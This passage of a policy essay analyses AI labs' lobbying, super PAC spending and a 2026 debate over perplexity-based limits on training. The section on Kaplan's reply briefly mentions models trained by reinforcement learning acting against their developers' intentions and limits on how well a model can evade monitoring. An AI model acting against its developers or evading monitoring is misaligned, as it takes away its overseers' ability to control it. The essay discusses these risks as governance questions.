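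The study did not measure whether citations changed any rule. Tran and colleagues review an earlier analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Comments probably affect legislation even less, because Congress has no duty to consider them.

### The money

Lobbying on AI grew quickly before most of the fights over state laws. According to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. OpenAI disclosed $260,000 in federal lobbying for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic disclosed $280,000, $720,000 and slightly more than $3 million for the same years. Meta disclosed over $26 million for 2025, though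 that covered all its federal lobbying, not just AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic spent nearly the same amount on federal lobbying in 2025 while taking opposite sides on preempting state laws. The totals show that federal policy had become more important to both companies, but not what either wanted. They also leave out state lobbying and much of the work done by trade associations. Meta's larger budget is poor evidence of greater influence, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that a side's resources barely predicted its success.

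Campaign spending is much larger. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of such groups that favors a single national AI policy, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally with his wife, Anna. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival group, Public First, to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm, Public First Action, in February 2026.

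The two sides spent against each other in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. According to *The AI Safety Racket Goes Full Tammany Hall*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million on advertisements against Bores when the Anthropic-funded group began spending $450,000 to help him. These figures are best treated as rough, because they date from partway through the contest and the source is clearly biased.

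The spending against Bores makes the most sense as a warning to other legislators. One more supporter of AI safety in a House of 435 members would change little, but a state legislator who watches an opponent spend a million dollars against a colleague may hesitate to sponsor a bill. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that Andreessen Horowitz had achieved something similar in 2023 just by announcing that it would make political donations. Many officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

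In June 2026 OpenAI named the RAISE Act as part of the foundation for a national law, while a group that its president, Brockman, had funded was working against the act's sponsor. The donations were Brockman's own, so they don't prove that OpenAI was insincere. But a legislator trying to predict how the company would respond to a strict bill had reason to consider them along with the blueprint.

The November elections are a poor test of either group's power. Democrats won the House, which reduced the chance of broad preemption, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Both groups support candidates from both parties, so a change in party control can't be counted as a victory for either group. Super PACs can also make themselves look more successful by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, a version of the selection problem that affects labs' proposals.

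### Whom would a limit on perplexity favor?

In late 2026 the labs began debating a new kind of rule, which offers a fresh test of their motives. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs use a measurement called perplexity to set limits on AI development. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each further step (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4.

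Labs train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for good answers to problems such as coding tasks. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

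Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that better prediction drives most advances in AI and published OpenAI's own measurements. He expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that labs promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

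A limit on loss per token could give OpenAI an advantage. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If the first model divides the passage into 130 tokens, its average loss is 0.70 per token. If the second divides it into 182, its average is 0.50. If companies had to stop training once loss fell below 0.60 per token, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue.

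A naive version of the limit would therefore stop Anthropic first. But this is weak evidence that OpenAI designed the measure to hurt its rival, because the companies could fix the problem by measuring loss per character, and Pachocki had left room for other measurements.

Kaplan's main objection is harder to fix. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but pointed out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using a general capability score:

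| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss but scored 22 points apart. A loss limit would thus favor whichever lab gets the most from reinforcement learning. OpenAI could clearly make large gains that way, since it built the models Kaplan used as examples. The comparison does not show whether Anthropic could do equally well, so it is unclear which of the two would benefit.

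Kaplan also thought labs could cheat by adjusting their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, he expected companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. In support, he said that flaws in some of Anthropic's thousands of training environments had contributed to recent incidents, which a company interested only in its reputation would have had little reason to disclose.

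He wanted labs to track three other things: how capable a model is when training is finished, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Limits on each would favor different companies. A limit on finished capability would bind whichever lab had the best model, regardless of how the lab built it. A limit on evading monitoring would reward the lab with the best monitors, and a limit on automated research would fall hardest on the lab that had automated the most. Khan's warning about letting labs help design such measures applies to these too.

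Mutual restraint is the incentive that best fits both sides' proposals, since OpenAI and Anthropic could each slow down without losing ground to the other. Neither proposal looks like an attempt to keep out small competitors. Almost any fixed limit on capability binds the leading labs first, while a company a year behind can keep training until it reaches the same point. A limit would therefore help Meta, and it would help Chinese developers too unless they also accepted it.

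Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the measurements gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that this was a real disadvantage. The debate shows that both companies were willing to share information, but agreeing to stop and leaving a finished model unreleased would be much harder. Neither company had committed itself to a specific limit by early December.

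### Which motives the evidence can separate

Of the possible motives, a desire to burden small rivals has the least evidence behind it. The labs have asked for high thresholds since 2023, and most large developers opposed SB 1047 even though it exempted start-ups. Licensing might have protected incumbents whatever the labs intended, but they stopped asking for it. There is more reason to suspect that labs want to slow large competitors, because export controls and obligations on open models can do that.

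There is strong evidence that OpenAI wants a single national rule. Between 2024 and the summer of 2026, it changed its positions on testing, audits and liability but kept asking for limits on what states could do. The main evidence against this is its September endorsement of four California bills. Representative Trahan's proposed federal floor would be a good test, because it would create most of the safety duties OpenAI says it wants without making the rules uniform across states. If OpenAI supported that bill, its critics would have to take its safety arguments more seriously.

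A wish to codify existing practice explains Anthropic's support for SB 53, which the company said would formalize what labs already did. It can't explain why both labs supported compulsory outside evaluation in 2026, which would have required new work. OpenAI's support is better explained by a wish to prevent worse rules. The clearest sign is its quick switch in Illinois from supporting near-immunity to supporting audits. OpenAI attributed its later changes of mind to AI becoming more capable. AI had become more capable, but political pressure had risen at the same time, so the dates alone can't show which mattered more.

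Fear of arbitrary officials is similarly hard to isolate in Anthropic's case, because the company already distrusted official discretion before it lost Fable 5.

The hardest motives to tell apart are sincere concern about safety, the wish for a good reputation and the wish to bind competitors, because any of them would lead a lab to publish a framework, testify for regulation and sign a letter supporting a bill. A lab's spending helps a little in distinguishing them. Anthropic's $20 million donation was more than six times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025. That is a lot to pay for publicity, but the company did get publicity from the gift by announcing it.

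Labs' private conduct is more informative than their public positions, because it earns them no public credit. Wei and colleagues reported that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Anthropic's record is mixed. According to Amodei, it privately gave California a stronger draft of SB 53, but the bill it gave congressional offices in 2026 was weaker than its published framework.

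A lab's support for a rule is also more convincing when the lab would be among the first to suffer from it. Anthropic was nearly in that position in June 2026, when it asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models while officials were already worried about what its own Mythos model could do. By October, after temporarily losing Fable 5, it was circulating a bill that would have required the government to convince a judge before blocking a model.
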